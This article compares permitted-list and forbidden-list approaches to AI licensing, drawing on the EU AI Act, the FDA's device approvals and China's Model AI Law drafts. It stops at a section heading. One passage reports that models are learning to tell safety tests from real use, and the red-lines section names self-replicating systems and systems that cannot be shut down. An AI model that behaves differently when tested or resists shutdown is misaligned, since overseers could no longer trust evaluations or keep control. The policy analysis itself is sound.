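# Should AI licensing list what is forbidden or what is permitted?

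## What a licence list does and what happens to everything not on it

AI licensing means that a person or company needs the government's permission before developing, releasing or using an AI system. In the United States, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) described a bill under which a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI. Chinese legal scholars have been redrafting a proposed permit system since 2023. Any licensing law has to separate what people may do from what they may not, and many do so with a list.

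A permitted list, which trade lawyers call a positive list, names what the law allows, and everything else is barred until someone adds or approves it. A forbidden list, or negative list, names what the law bans or restricts, and everything else is allowed.

Suppose a legislature knows of five uses for AI: translating documents, drafting letters, writing software, screening job applicants and recognising faces in a crowd. It wants to allow the first three and ban the last two. It could list the three permitted uses or the two forbidden ones, and the effect would at first be the same. If people start letting AI systems negotiate and sign contracts for them a year later, neither list will mention this use, so it will be illegal under the permitted list but legal under the forbidden one.

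A list's default rule determines how the law treats anything the list leaves out. Programmers face the same problem in computer security with allowlists and denylists. CodePath, which teaches programming, warns that the two are "not exact opposites", because they handle future, unknown cases differently even when they agree on every known case.

The default rule also determines who has to get the law changed. People who want contract-signing agents must persuade an official to add them to a permitted list, while people who fear the agents must persuade an official to add them to a forbidden list. If an overworked regulator does nothing for two years, the agents stay illegal for that time in the country with the permitted list and legal in the country with the forbidden list, even though no official in either country has taken a view on them.

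Positive and negative lists can be equivalent only for the sectors that trade negotiators can name when they sign. The European Commission's *Positive and negative listing*, an explainer on trade agreements, says that a country can reach the same degree of openness with either technique, but it also notes that sectors missing from a negative list are open by default. The equivalence therefore ends when something new appears, which happens all the time in AI.

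### Banned, permitted, filed or free

So far the example has had two outcomes, legal and illegal. Real laws have at least four, and the words "permitted" and "forbidden" don't clearly distinguish them.

The law may ban an activity outright, so that nobody can apply for permission. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence. The law may instead require a permit, which makes the activity illegal until an official approves it. Or it may require only a filing, which means the developer notifies the regulator and carries on without waiting for an answer. Other activities require no permit or notice, although the ordinary law on fraud, negligence and so on still applies to them.

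The distinction between a permit and a filing is the easiest to miss, since both involve sending forms to an office. If officials don't respond, a company waiting for a permit must keep its product off the market, while one that has only made a filing can go ahead and sell. If officials can refuse to accept a filing, and the product is illegal without one, then the filing is really a permit. EU law has a duty close to a pure notice. Under *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's page, the provider of a general-purpose model that crosses a set threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects that argument, it classifies the model as posing systemic risk, but the provider doesn't need permission to proceed.

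These four treatments apply to what a list leaves out as much as to what it names. *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a draft law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences available in English from DigiChina, requires a permit for products and services on its list and a filing for everything else. The regulator has 45 days from accepting a permit application, plus a possible ten more, to grant or refuse it. Under that draft, the developer of the contract-signing agent from the example would only have to file before going ahead.

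### Two meanings of "negative list"

The scholars call their list a negative list, but their draft allows work on a listed item with permission. It prohibits working on one without permission, or beyond the scope of the permission granted. DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* is a forum of short commentaries on the draft. In it, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, the group that organised the translation, described the list as a set of items that need a government permit, and Hunter Dorwart, a lawyer, pointed out that the draft contains no list of prohibited applications. The name misled another contributor, the writer Johanna Costigan, who described it as a list of firms and services that are "off-limits".

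The confusion is understandable, because China's best-known negative list, which covers market access for businesses of every kind, contains both prohibitions and approval requirements. The 2025 edition has 106 entries. According to UNCTAD's *Investment Policy Monitor*, six categories are fully prohibited and the rest need government approval. All types of business may enter fields outside that list on an equal footing, as China Daily's *Negative list updated to further ease market access* (2025) reported, whereas the AI draft would still require a filing for activities not on its list. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, the June 2025 version of the scholars' draft by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, again bases its licensing and registry regime on a negative list.

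A forbidden list is better called a permit-required list if people may do what is on it with a permit. How permissive such a list is depends heavily on its length and wording. Mingli Shi, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, observed that an extensive or vague list could hold the technology back even though its drafters meant to protect progress. The reverse is true of a permitted list, where an entry reading "office work" would allow a great deal that its drafters never pictured.

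### What the entries can be

The example listed uses, which is how most people imagine a licence list. The EU's AI Act does this in part, with an annex of high-risk uses. But a legislature can also list capabilities, models or developers.

A list of capabilities describes what a system can do, regardless of how anyone uses it. The ban that Sanders and Casar propose is based on such a list and would cover systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a milder version. It would write five risk domains into statute, including offensive cyber capability and the automation of AI research, and require large developers to test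 for each and meet federal standards. The regulator could add domains but could not summarily remove one.

A list of models identifies them by name or by a measurable trait. The usual trait is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and the usual threshold is 10^26 operations. The EU uses both methods. Models that cross a threshold fall into the systemic-risk class, the Commission can also designate models itself, and it must publish an up-to-date list of the models in that class.

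A law that lists developers applies to companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers sample wording that would cover any firm spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. ARI's blueprint combines a model threshold with a company threshold. It covers a developer only if the developer has begun training a model at or above 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

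Which models escape licensing depends on what the law targets. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024, which beat many larger models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in the Californian bill then under debate. ARI accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy and wants the regulator to move eventually to a definition based on capabilities. Capabilities are closer to what people worry about, but someone has to measure them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that they may be impossible to determine until training ends, and perhaps even afterwards. They add that a law triggered by dangerous findings would give developers a reason not to look for them. A spending threshold is easy to check but would not cover a cheap model from a small firm.

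### Why general-purpose systems strain a list of uses

For a narrow system, it hardly matters whether a licence covers the software or its use. Software that scores loan applications does only that, so licensing the software also licenses the use. A general-purpose system can do many different tasks, including some that its developer did not plan or test for. The same model can translate a menu and rank job applicants without being modified.

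As a result, the developer does not choose how the system is used. The EU's AI Act classifies systems largely by their "intended purpose", which it defines as the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that with general-purpose AI, the user settles that purpose in practice, and a user who puts the system to a high-risk use may take on the provider's legal obligations. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's marketing promotes it.

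If the entry attaches to the whole system, even a product someone uses to translate a menu must meet the standards for ranking job applicants. If it attaches to the user, the regulator has to monitor an enormous number of people, most of whom have never read the list. A list of permitted uses creates the same problem at release, because a developer cannot release only the approved part of a general-purpose model. The developer would have to train the model to refuse all other uses or filter users' requests, and neither method is fully reliable.

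Uses also lack clear boundaries. Texas legislators considered a bill in 2025, HB 1709, that would have required paperwork for AI systems making decisions with a "material impact" on a person's access to jobs, banking, healthcare and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a small business that advertises a job on social media, where an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The bill plausibly covers that decision, so the business would need an impact assessment to post the job, and conceivably one for having a language model help with the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan are critics of the bill and read it at its broadest, and a court might well have read it more narrowly. But the difficulty is real, and it affects permitted lists too. In the five-use example, writing a job description could count as drafting letters, which the law allows, or as part of screening applicants,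 which it does not.

The abilities missing from a licence list also include those that nobody knew about when it was written. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect that frontier AI may open up new forms of scientific, commercial and military activity, which legislators, most of them generalists, will struggle to foresee. Some new abilities appear after a model is finished, because what a system can do depends partly on the software and other models that people connect to it, and on how much computing power they let it use on a question. The same model reliably does better on many tasks when given longer to think. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, reported that improvements increasingly come from work done on models after their initial training.

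Testing before release would catch some of these novel capabilities, but less reliably than one would like. The same assessment found that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that this undermines the tests. A model that behaves differently when tested can pass without the examiners seeing everything it can do. So even a diligent legislature with good advice and the latest test results will publish a list of uses that is already incomplete.

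### Government licences and copyright licences

Developers also write lists of uses, in documents that are also called licences. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, usually attaches terms for copying and running them, and some of these terms restrict use. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for instance, incorporates a policy listing prohibited uses. This is a forbidden list, but no government issued it. It binds only people who take the model on those terms, the company decides whether to enforce it, and it doesn't apply to a rival's model with the same abilities. Lawyers also dispute whether copyright protects model weights.

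Both senses of "licence" can appear in a discussion of the same statute. PrivacyTools' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a wiki article, explains that the EU places lighter duties on general-purpose models released under a "free and open source licence". The copyright holder grants that kind of licence to the public, and by the usual definition of open source it may not restrict what people use the software for. The state grants a government licence to the developer or user, and working without one is an offence against the state, whether or not the copyright holder objects.

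There are three main positions on what an AI licensing law should list. One is to list the permitted uses and bar the rest, so that a new use needs approval first. Another is to list what the law bans or restricts and leave the rest free, or nearly free, so that a new use goes ahead unless someone stops it. The third is to license developers, or systems with certain capabilities, regardless of use. Supporters of the three positions disagree about how much ends up permitted, what happens to uses nobody foresaw, whether the government can withdraw a permission once people rely on it, who gets to shape the list, and how fast the list can change.

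## The case for permitting only what is listed

Listing what is permitted puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to justify a system before putting it on the market. If the law lists only what is forbidden, a regulator who suspects that a hiring system discriminates has to find the system, obtain the evidence and win a case, often against a company with far more money and engineers.

### Unlawful until justified

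The legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) make the fullest version of this argument in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*. They want the law to presume that high-risk AI is unlawful and to put the burden of rebutting that presumption on developers, vendors and users. To get a licence, a provider would have to show that its system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable.

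Malgieri and Pasquale object that punishing harm afterwards comes too late and costs companies too little. Large companies treat fines as a business expense, lawsuits take years, and opaque systems hide most of the abuses people might sue over. A late ban can also do damage. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT, which distressed some people who had come to rely on them. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act, but by then it could only choose between two harms that a decision before release would have avoided.

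The provider must supply a justification, which requires a norm and proof that the system meets it. An explanation only describes how the system reached its result. A lender might clearly explain that its software marks down applicants from certain streets and still have no justification for doing so. Malgieri and Pasquale take their norms from Article 5 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. An employer with a hiring system would have to prove that it uses only the data needed to pick the best candidate, which excludes marital status and fertility, and that the data and the algorithm are both accurate. A public authority would decide based on a written statement, which would then be published in full or in summary so that rejected applicants could use it to contest a decision.

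Under one of these norms, the provider should show that the algorithm was not repurposed from another use. This is sensible for software that scores or recognises people, but nearly every product built on a general-purpose language model would fail the test if a regulator applied it literally.

The proposal's scope is less clear than its title suggests. Malgieri and Pasquale use the definition of high risk from the draft EU AI Act, which covered AI in products such as cars, lifts and medical devices, plus eight areas including education, employment and policing. Elsewhere in the article they require a licence for all AI systems before sale, partly because the draft's high-risk list left out chatbots and deepfakes. The scheme is a permitted list in the full sense only if all AI systems need a licence. If the requirement covers only the high-risk categories, the scheme is a permit-required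 list with a demanding permit.

Either version would take effect gradually. Regulators would start with the most troubling practices of the largest companies, perhaps with systems that affect more than a million people. Small firms would face lighter duties but no blanket exemption, since a start-up that scores students can do serious harm.

In the article's best example, researchers studied people who searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease and found tremors in their mouse movements too slight for a human observer to notice. A healthcare provider could get a license to infer the disease from these tremors and offer an early diagnosis, while a company that wanted to discriminate against these people could not. Someone drafting a list of forbidden uses would be unlikely to think of mouse tremors. With a list of permitted uses, the drafter doesn't need to, because the inference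 stays illegal until somebody gives a good reason for making it.

Malgieri and Pasquale admit that their standard "may not seem administrable now". They leave the grounds for refusing a licence and the cost of running the system to later work. They suggest that licence fees could fund the regulator, as drug companies' fees help fund the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### Evidence as the price of entry

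Drug approval supplies a second argument. A company that tests a drug properly pays for the trial and may get a result that ruins the product, while a rival that skips the trial saves the money and can sound just as confident. Without regulation, companies therefore have good reasons to run few trials or weak ones. If the government requires trials before a drug can be sold, any company that wants to sell one has to run them, and regulators and doctors learn things about the drug they otherwise would not.

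In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examine how well "approval regulation", which requires a minimum of experiment and makes the licence depend at least partly on the results, would carry over from drugs to AI. They doubt that simply copying drug approval would work, because frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, lacks several things that make it possible. A regulator can define a drug by its molecule, but it is much harder to tell whether a model is still the same product after its developer has updated it or a customer has connected it to new tools. Nobody can put sensible probabilities on some of the harms feared from AI. Harm may also spread to people who never used the product, whom an ordinary trial would not follow. Several companies share the work of building, adapting and running a system, so it is unclear which of them should apply for the licence.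 Carpenter and Ezell expect better testing methods, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, to ease some of these problems.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a plan for approval regulation of frontier AI, is more favourable. It recommends that governments seriously consider the idea, but also sets out enabling steps to take before applying it to frontier models.

Organisations that use allowlists for computer security let their machines run only approved programs. This blocks malicious software that nobody has seen before, but someone has to vet each new program and keep the list current as approved programs are updated.

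### How the FDA authorises AI medical devices

The nearest thing to a working permitted list for AI is the FDA's regime for medical devices. It runs roughly as follows.

1. The developer works out whether its software counts as a medical device at all. This can be difficult, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, and for some kinds of software the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules.
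2. The developer states an intended use, such as flagging possible bleeding on a head scan so that a radiologist looks at that scan first.
3. The developer applies by one of the three routes that the FDA names in its bulletins. For 510(k) clearance it must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A De Novo request is for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and asks for the most evidence.
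4. The FDA reviews safety and effectiveness for that intended use. The agency's description, quoted in AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*, includes a check that the studies were diverse enough for the use in question.

A successful developer may then market the device for the stated use. To claim a substantially different use later, the developer has to go back to the FDA.

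The FDA also publishes a list of AI devices it has authorised, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. It describes the list as a resource for identifying such devices and does not claim that it is complete. Permission comes from the agency's decision on each device, so a device can be missing from the list and still be legal.

As of September 2026, the FDA's list had 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The first dates from 1995. About three quarters are in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The Medical Futurist also found that none of them uses generative AI or runs on a large language model, so the FDA has not authorised any general-purpose language model as a medical device. It has approved many narrow tools,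 each for a specific intended use.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how it might handle devices that use generative AI. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Innolitics, describes a grid with two axes. One measures how independently the software acts, from offering information to acting without human supervision, and the other measures how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Developers would need the most evidence for functions that score high on both, whether or not a language model is involved. The FDA's paper is not guidance and changes no policy.

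Two of the FDA's ideas bear on permitted lists. The first would let the developer of a foundation model, the general-purpose model underneath a product, file technical details with the agency. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that filing would not authorise the model for any device use, and that each company building on the model would still have to prove its own product safe and effective. Permission would therefore still apply to each use, even if hundreds of products shared a model. The second idea is to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, which the agency is considering, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This would move some of the proof to the period after release, which Malgieri and Pasquale object to.

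The FDA's record gives rather weak support to the claim that approval produces evidence. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, summarised a study of 1,357 authorised AI devices. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The companies did submit evidence, but most of it didn't show whether patients did better. This is not very surprising, because many devices reach the market through 510(k), where the applicant has to show similarity to an older product. Approval gets companies to produce the evidence that the standard requires and little beyond it. If a licensing law for AI required only a benchmark score, developers would mostly submit just that.

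### Uses outside the licence

The FDA authorises a device for an intended use, but a doctor may lawfully use it for something else. This off-label use is common with drugs. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) estimated that about a fifth of US prescriptions for widely used drugs were off-label, most with little or no scientific support. Critics of permitted lists can fairly ask what the list achieves if people ignore its limits once they have the product.

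The problem is small for narrow software. But if the FDA authorised a product built on a general-purpose model for summarising patients' notes, a doctor could also ask it for a diagnosis, and it would give one unless the developer had managed to block such requests. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the agency has identified unclear boundaries of intended use as a risk. People also describe their symptoms to ordinary chatbots, which generally fall outside the device rules if their developers claim no medical purpose. MedTech Dive reported that the spread of consumer tools is one reason the agency is looking more closely at generative AI.

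Malgieri and Pasquale would address this by requiring users, as well as developers, to justify what they do. A hospital that wanted to use the note summariser for diagnosis would need a licence for that use. Hospitals and doctors are unlikely to welcome this. Groups representing them have been lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

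A more modest reply is that intended use still controls what companies may advertise. A company that promotes a device for an unauthorised use risks enforcement, so it can't openly build a business on that use. Individuals can still improvise privately, but the rule covers much of the use that happens at scale. This reply is weaker for general-purpose AI than for drugs, because millions of people can find a new use for a chatbot within a week without any advertising.

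### Rigid standards and large incumbents

Another objection is that a licence can be harsher than a ban. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, calls licensing and prohibition "two sides of the same coin" but considers licensing worse, because its standard for approval before sale is "even more rigid". Under a ban on discriminatory output, a new company can launch a chatbot and faces punishment if the output breaks the rule. Under licensing, it must first prove that the chatbot is fair and accurate enough, which may cost more than a start-up has. Zhang expects many newcomers to give up and established companies to become harder to displace.

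Zhang would rather rely on competition. People who get bad answers from one chatbot can check them elsewhere and switch to a better one, so companies have a reason to improve without being told to. But Zhang accepts regulation of privacy and copyright, where the market does not correct itself, and concedes that governments might ban some content, such as hate speech and deepfakes.

The argument is much stronger for chatbots than for the systems that Malgieri and Pasquale mostly have in mind. People who dislike a chatbot can stop using it, but a job applicant rejected by software didn't choose it and may not know it exists. The employer who chose it may be happy with it. In that case, competition among vendors will improve the product for employers, which may or may not help applicants. The burden on new firms is a problem for both kinds of system. Malgieri and Pasquale would give small firms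 lighter duties, but duties that are too light would let through the student-scoring start-up they worry about.

The FDA's figures fit both sides. The agency's list grew by 163 devices in a year, so requiring approval has not closed the market for narrow tools. No device on the list is based on a language model, which is closer to what Zhang would predict, although the figures don't include how many developers applied and how many never tried. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported grading devices by autonomy and consequence, but warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

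### Exemptions

A permitted list is only as strict as its exemptions, and American food law is the standard example. In 1958 Congress required companies to get approval for new food additives before using them, but it exempted substances "generally recognized as safe", which suited ingredients like salt and vinegar. The FDA later let companies decide for themselves that a new ingredient qualified, and made it voluntary to tell the agency. The law still barred unapproved additives, but companies themselves cleared most new ingredients. The Environmental Working Group, a campaigning organisation, counted 766 new food chemicals between 2000 and 2021 and found that 756 had come in through the exemption, while companies had asked for formal approval only ten times.

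Medical AI also has a small exemption. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes an FDA pilot in which four companies may offer digital health tools to patients without the standard marketing authorisation if they send the agency data on real-world performance. Critics object that the companies largely set their own safety boundaries. Still, the FDA knows who the four companies are and receives their results, whereas a food company could add an ingredient without the agency knowing.

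Defenders of permitted lists can answer that the food exemption was badly designed and that legislators can write a better one. A law could require every company that relies on an exemption to notify the regulator and publish its reasons, and it could make the exemption lapse after a few years. These are good precautions, but companies will still look for ways to avoid approval, and they will look harder the more burdensome approval is. A law covering most uses of AI would also need many exemptions to keep the regulator's queue manageable. Malgieri and Pasquale already allow for one when they suggest that a regulator might treat older applications as licensed and require permission only for new ones. Depending on the cutoff date, that could exempt the most widely used AI systems in the world.

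## The case for forbidding only what is listed

A regulator with a permitted list has to examine every new use of AI, including the majority that nobody minds. A legislature can avoid most of that work by listing only the uses it wants to stop or control. Supporters of this approach also think it is fairer to people with new ideas, who don't have to persuade an official before trying them.

### Free unless the law says otherwise

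The argument from liberty is much older than AI. Under France's Declaration of the Rights of Man (1789), the law may forbid only actions that harm society, and nobody may prevent what the law does not forbid. Someone who wants to plan a funeral with a chatbot's help therefore doesn't have to justify it. To stop them, the government has to identify a harm and pass a law forbidding that use. Malgieri and Pasquale would instead require developers to justify their systems, at least for high-risk AI.

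The principle suits private people better than the state. In 1979 James Malone, an English antique dealer, complained in court that the Post Office had tapped his telephone for the police. The judge, Robert Megarry, reasoned that England is a country "where everything is permitted except what is expressly forbidden", and that no law forbade tapping. Five years later the European Court of Human Rights found a breach of Malone's right to private life, because English law did not define clearly enough when the police could tap a phone. Parliament then passed a statute. So the liberty argument supports a forbidden list for companies and individuals, but it doesn't entitle the police to experiment with face recognition just because no law forbids it.

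The best-known economic version comes from the American policy analyst Adam Thierer (2014), who argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that "experimentation with new technologies and business models should generally be permitted by default". People can only discover what a new technology is good for by trying things, and most of what they try either works or fails without hurting anyone. A law designed to prevent the worst outcomes also prevents the best ones. Ordinary law still applies to uses that are not on the list, and the legislature can add a use once it understands the harm.

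Prudent officials will also refuse or delay approval too often, because they may lose their jobs if they approve a harmful product, whereas hardly anyone complains about a useful product that never reached the market.

Suppose people find 1,000 new uses for a general-purpose model in a year, and 20 of them are harmful. With a permitted list, officials must review all 1,000 to let 980 through. If each review takes a week, one official would need about twenty years. With a forbidden list, officials need to find and ban only the 20 harmful uses. These numbers are invented, but the argument holds as long as harmful uses are rare and do limited damage before anyone notices them. It fails if one harmful use is bad enough to outweigh the benefits of the 980 harmless ones. Thierer accepts this, and allows for some precaution where a technology threatens tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic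 harm. Much of the disagreement with supporters of licensing is about how many uses of AI fit that description.

There is some evidence that a stricter default may discourage new products. The GDPR works somewhat like a permitted list, since a company may process personal data only on one of six legal grounds, such as consent or a contract. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps, and that the number of new ones fell by half after it took effect. But the GDPR also introduced many other duties and heavy fines, so the default rule can't account for the whole effect. Europeans may also be better off without some of the lost apps.

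### Red lines

Some people who fear AI much more than Thierer does also want a list of what is forbidden. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. Its examples include giving AI systems control over nuclear weapons, using them for mass surveillance, and releasing systems that can copy themselves or that nobody can shut down.

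The organisers want a short list because governments that could never agree on a general AI law might still agree on a few things that none of them should do. There were earlier attempts at this. In *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a March 2024 meeting in Beijing at which scientists and industry leaders endorsed red lines for AI development. They add that the idea of "bottom lines", or non-negotiable standards, has been circulating among China's technical elite.

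Signing the call does not commit anyone to Thierer's default rule, because a government could ban everything the call mentions and still require a licence for every other use of AI. The call sets a minimum, whereas Thierer mainly wants to keep unlisted uses free. Some of the call's red lines are also harder to enforce than an ordinary ban. An inspector can discover a city's mass surveillance system by looking at what the city does, but finding out whether a model can copy itself requires testing the model, and the test may miss that ability.

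### The Model AI Law

The most direct proposal for licensing with a forbidden list is the Model AI Law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a draft that requires companies to have a permit to work on listed products. Zhou Hui, who leads the drafting group, explained its reasoning in 杨, 张 and colleagues (2024), *人工智能法*, a collection of short essays on whether China needs an AI law. Because AI changes quickly and has great potential, Zhou Hui wanted to avoid risk grades with unclear boundaries, which would leave companies unsure what to expect and raise their costs. DigiChina's forum quotes another drafter, Wang Jun, as saying that "clear and specified obligations can significantly improve the business environment".

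Small companies may benefit most from clarity. In the same collection, Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology reported from survey work that small and medium-sized Chinese AI firms generally knew little about the existing rules. Cheng warned that a law treating all firms alike could give large ones a competitive advantage.

Version 1.0 of the draft, published in August 2023, sets out the licensing system in Articles 23 to 32. Under Article 23, the national AI regulator would write the list and update it periodically. A company would need a permit before it started researching or developing a listed product.

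The conditions in DigiChina's translation are mostly about the applicant, which must be a legal entity established in China with a Chinese citizen in charge. It must have specialist staff for quality control, safety, human supervision and compliance, and management systems for quality, data security and ethics review. It also needs emergency procedures, technical means of keeping the AI safe and controllable, and enough premises and money. The company submits evidence of all this along with a security assessment. Unlike Malgieri and Pasquale, the drafters don't ask the company to show that its product is worth having.

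The regulator has 10 working days for a preliminary review of the papers. If something is missing, it can ask the company to supply it, and if the company fails to do so without good reason, the regulator treats the application as withdrawn. Once the papers are complete, the regulator has the 45 days, with a possible ten more, to decide, and it must give written reasons for a refusal. Article 27 doesn't settle what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. This is a serious gap for the company, since working without a permit is illegal.

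A permit covers a stated scope and period. The company must apply again if it goes beyond the scope, or if technical improvements, new settings or a different group of users change the risk. This requirement is sensible for a product that changes once a year. But the developer of a general-purpose model may release an improved version every few weeks, and users change what they do with the model all the time. If the regulator read Article 29 strictly, such a developer would always have an application pending.

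The regulator may suspend a company's permit only if the company has broken the law and had a major security incident, repeated incidents or repeated penalties. It may then set a deadline for corrections, and may revoke the permit only if the company misses that deadline or there is further trouble after the suspension. Anyone may report unlawful work on listed products. Anyone unsure about the rules has the right to ask the regulator to clarify them, which might help a firm that can't tell whether its product is on the list.

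### A list without contents

Firms would need that right because the draft creates a list but puts nothing on it. DigiChina's commentators saw this as its main weakness. Mingli Shi found no details or criteria for the list. Jason Zhou called the draft "hazy" on which capabilities count as high-risk and noted that it doesn't explain how the list would relate to the ethics reviews run by China's science ministry. In his view, whether the draft would balance innovation against safety depends on exactly what the regulator lists.

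The criticism is slightly too harsh, because the draft does contain a general test. Under Article 23, the regulator should consider how important an AI product is to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if someone attacked it, tampered with it, destroyed it or illegally obtained and used it. But the wording closely resembles the test for classifying data in China's Data Security Law, and it fits data better than AI because it is mostly about outsiders interfering with a system. A hiring system that discriminates while working as its owner intended doesn't obviously meet the test. A company with a new tutoring app also couldn't tell from Article 23 whether it needed a permit.

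This considerably weakens the argument that a negative list is clearer. Zhou Hui rejected risk grades because their boundaries would be unclear, but the negative list has clear boundaries only once someone has written it, and the group left the writing to an official.

### Later versions and a rival

The group published version 1.1 in September 2023 and version 2.0 in April 2024. Version 2.0 made the draft much more permissive towards products not on the list. According to Zhou Hui's account in 杨 and colleagues, it requires a filing only from providers with more than a certain number of users, and exempts anyone who only does research and development. A start-up with a contract-signing agent, which would have had to file under version 1.0, could now launch without filing and file later if the product became popular.

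Version 2.0 also offered reduced liability, under certain conditions, to people who give AI away as free and open-source software. This addressed a criticism from Qiheng Chen, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, that version 1.0 treated open-source models like any other, even though they often come from researchers who can't afford continuous compliance work.

Version 3.0 appeared in Chinese on 29 March 2025, according to 杨 in *智能向善的新解法*, and in English that June. It keeps the negative list. Zhou and colleagues describe several additions, including protections for whistleblowers, rights for end users, and a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI when it is hard to establish who or what caused a harm. Another addition would require an assessment of whether new and existing rules still suit the technology, which could help keep the list up to date, though none of these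 additions determines what goes on it.

Other Chinese scholars think even a permit-required list is too strict. In March 2024 a group from seven universities, including China University of Political Science and Law, published a rival draft, available in English as CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2024). It puts heavier duties on "critical AI" instead of using a negative list. Critical AI covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of capability. Wang and colleagues explain that developers of critical AI would notify the authorities and manage their risks, but would not need approval first. If such a system caused harm, the law would presume the developer was at fault unless the developer proved otherwise. For other AI, the injured person would have to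 prove fault.

Wang and colleagues, most of whom are also credited on version 3.0 of the Model AI Law, call their group's approach "precautionary" by comparison. That is fair, because a company whose product is on the negative list is in much the same position as one whose product is missing from a permitted list.

### Where China's official law stands

The Model AI Law has no legal force, and China has not passed an AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025) reported that the 2025 plan replaced it with a vaguer promise to advance legislation for AI's sound development. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who wrote about the rival draft, argued that this was a change of strategy rather than a loss of interest, since the new wording allows several laws on data, algorithms and particular industries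 as well as a general one.

The National People's Congress, China's national legislature, kept AI legislation in its plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft had appeared when Legal 500 published *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* in 2026. Signs of progress have since grown stronger. At the end of July, the government's planning agency promised to speed up work on the AI Law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). The agency made a similar promise about comprehensive legislation on 3 November, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which also noted that the country still had no unified national AI law. Three days later, the legislature's Standing Committee passed laws on cross-border corruption and the Antarctic and ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption*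 (2026) lists no AI law among the measures.

An eventual Chinese law is far from certain to use a negative list. Several legislators have proposed four tiers much like the EU's, with some practices banned, some strictly regulated, some subject to transparency rules and the rest considered low-risk. Geopolitechs considers it unlikely that China will adopt anything so comprehensive.

Meanwhile, China regulates AI through narrower rules, which suggest how a filing system might work. Providers of certain recommendation algorithms, deepfake tools and generative AI services must register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering them in China. Wang and colleagues count more than 2,500 registrations by August 2024. Some providers must also pass a security assessment before launch. Geopolitechs reported that in 2025 Shanghai's regulator opened investigations into three companies that had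 restored generative AI services without approval after it ordered them taken offline. In April 2026 the national regulator began a campaign whose targets included missing filings, according to Legal 500.

If a future Chinese law made companies wait for an official to accept their filings, products outside the negative list would be much less free than the Model AI Law was meant to make them.

### Two lists in EU law

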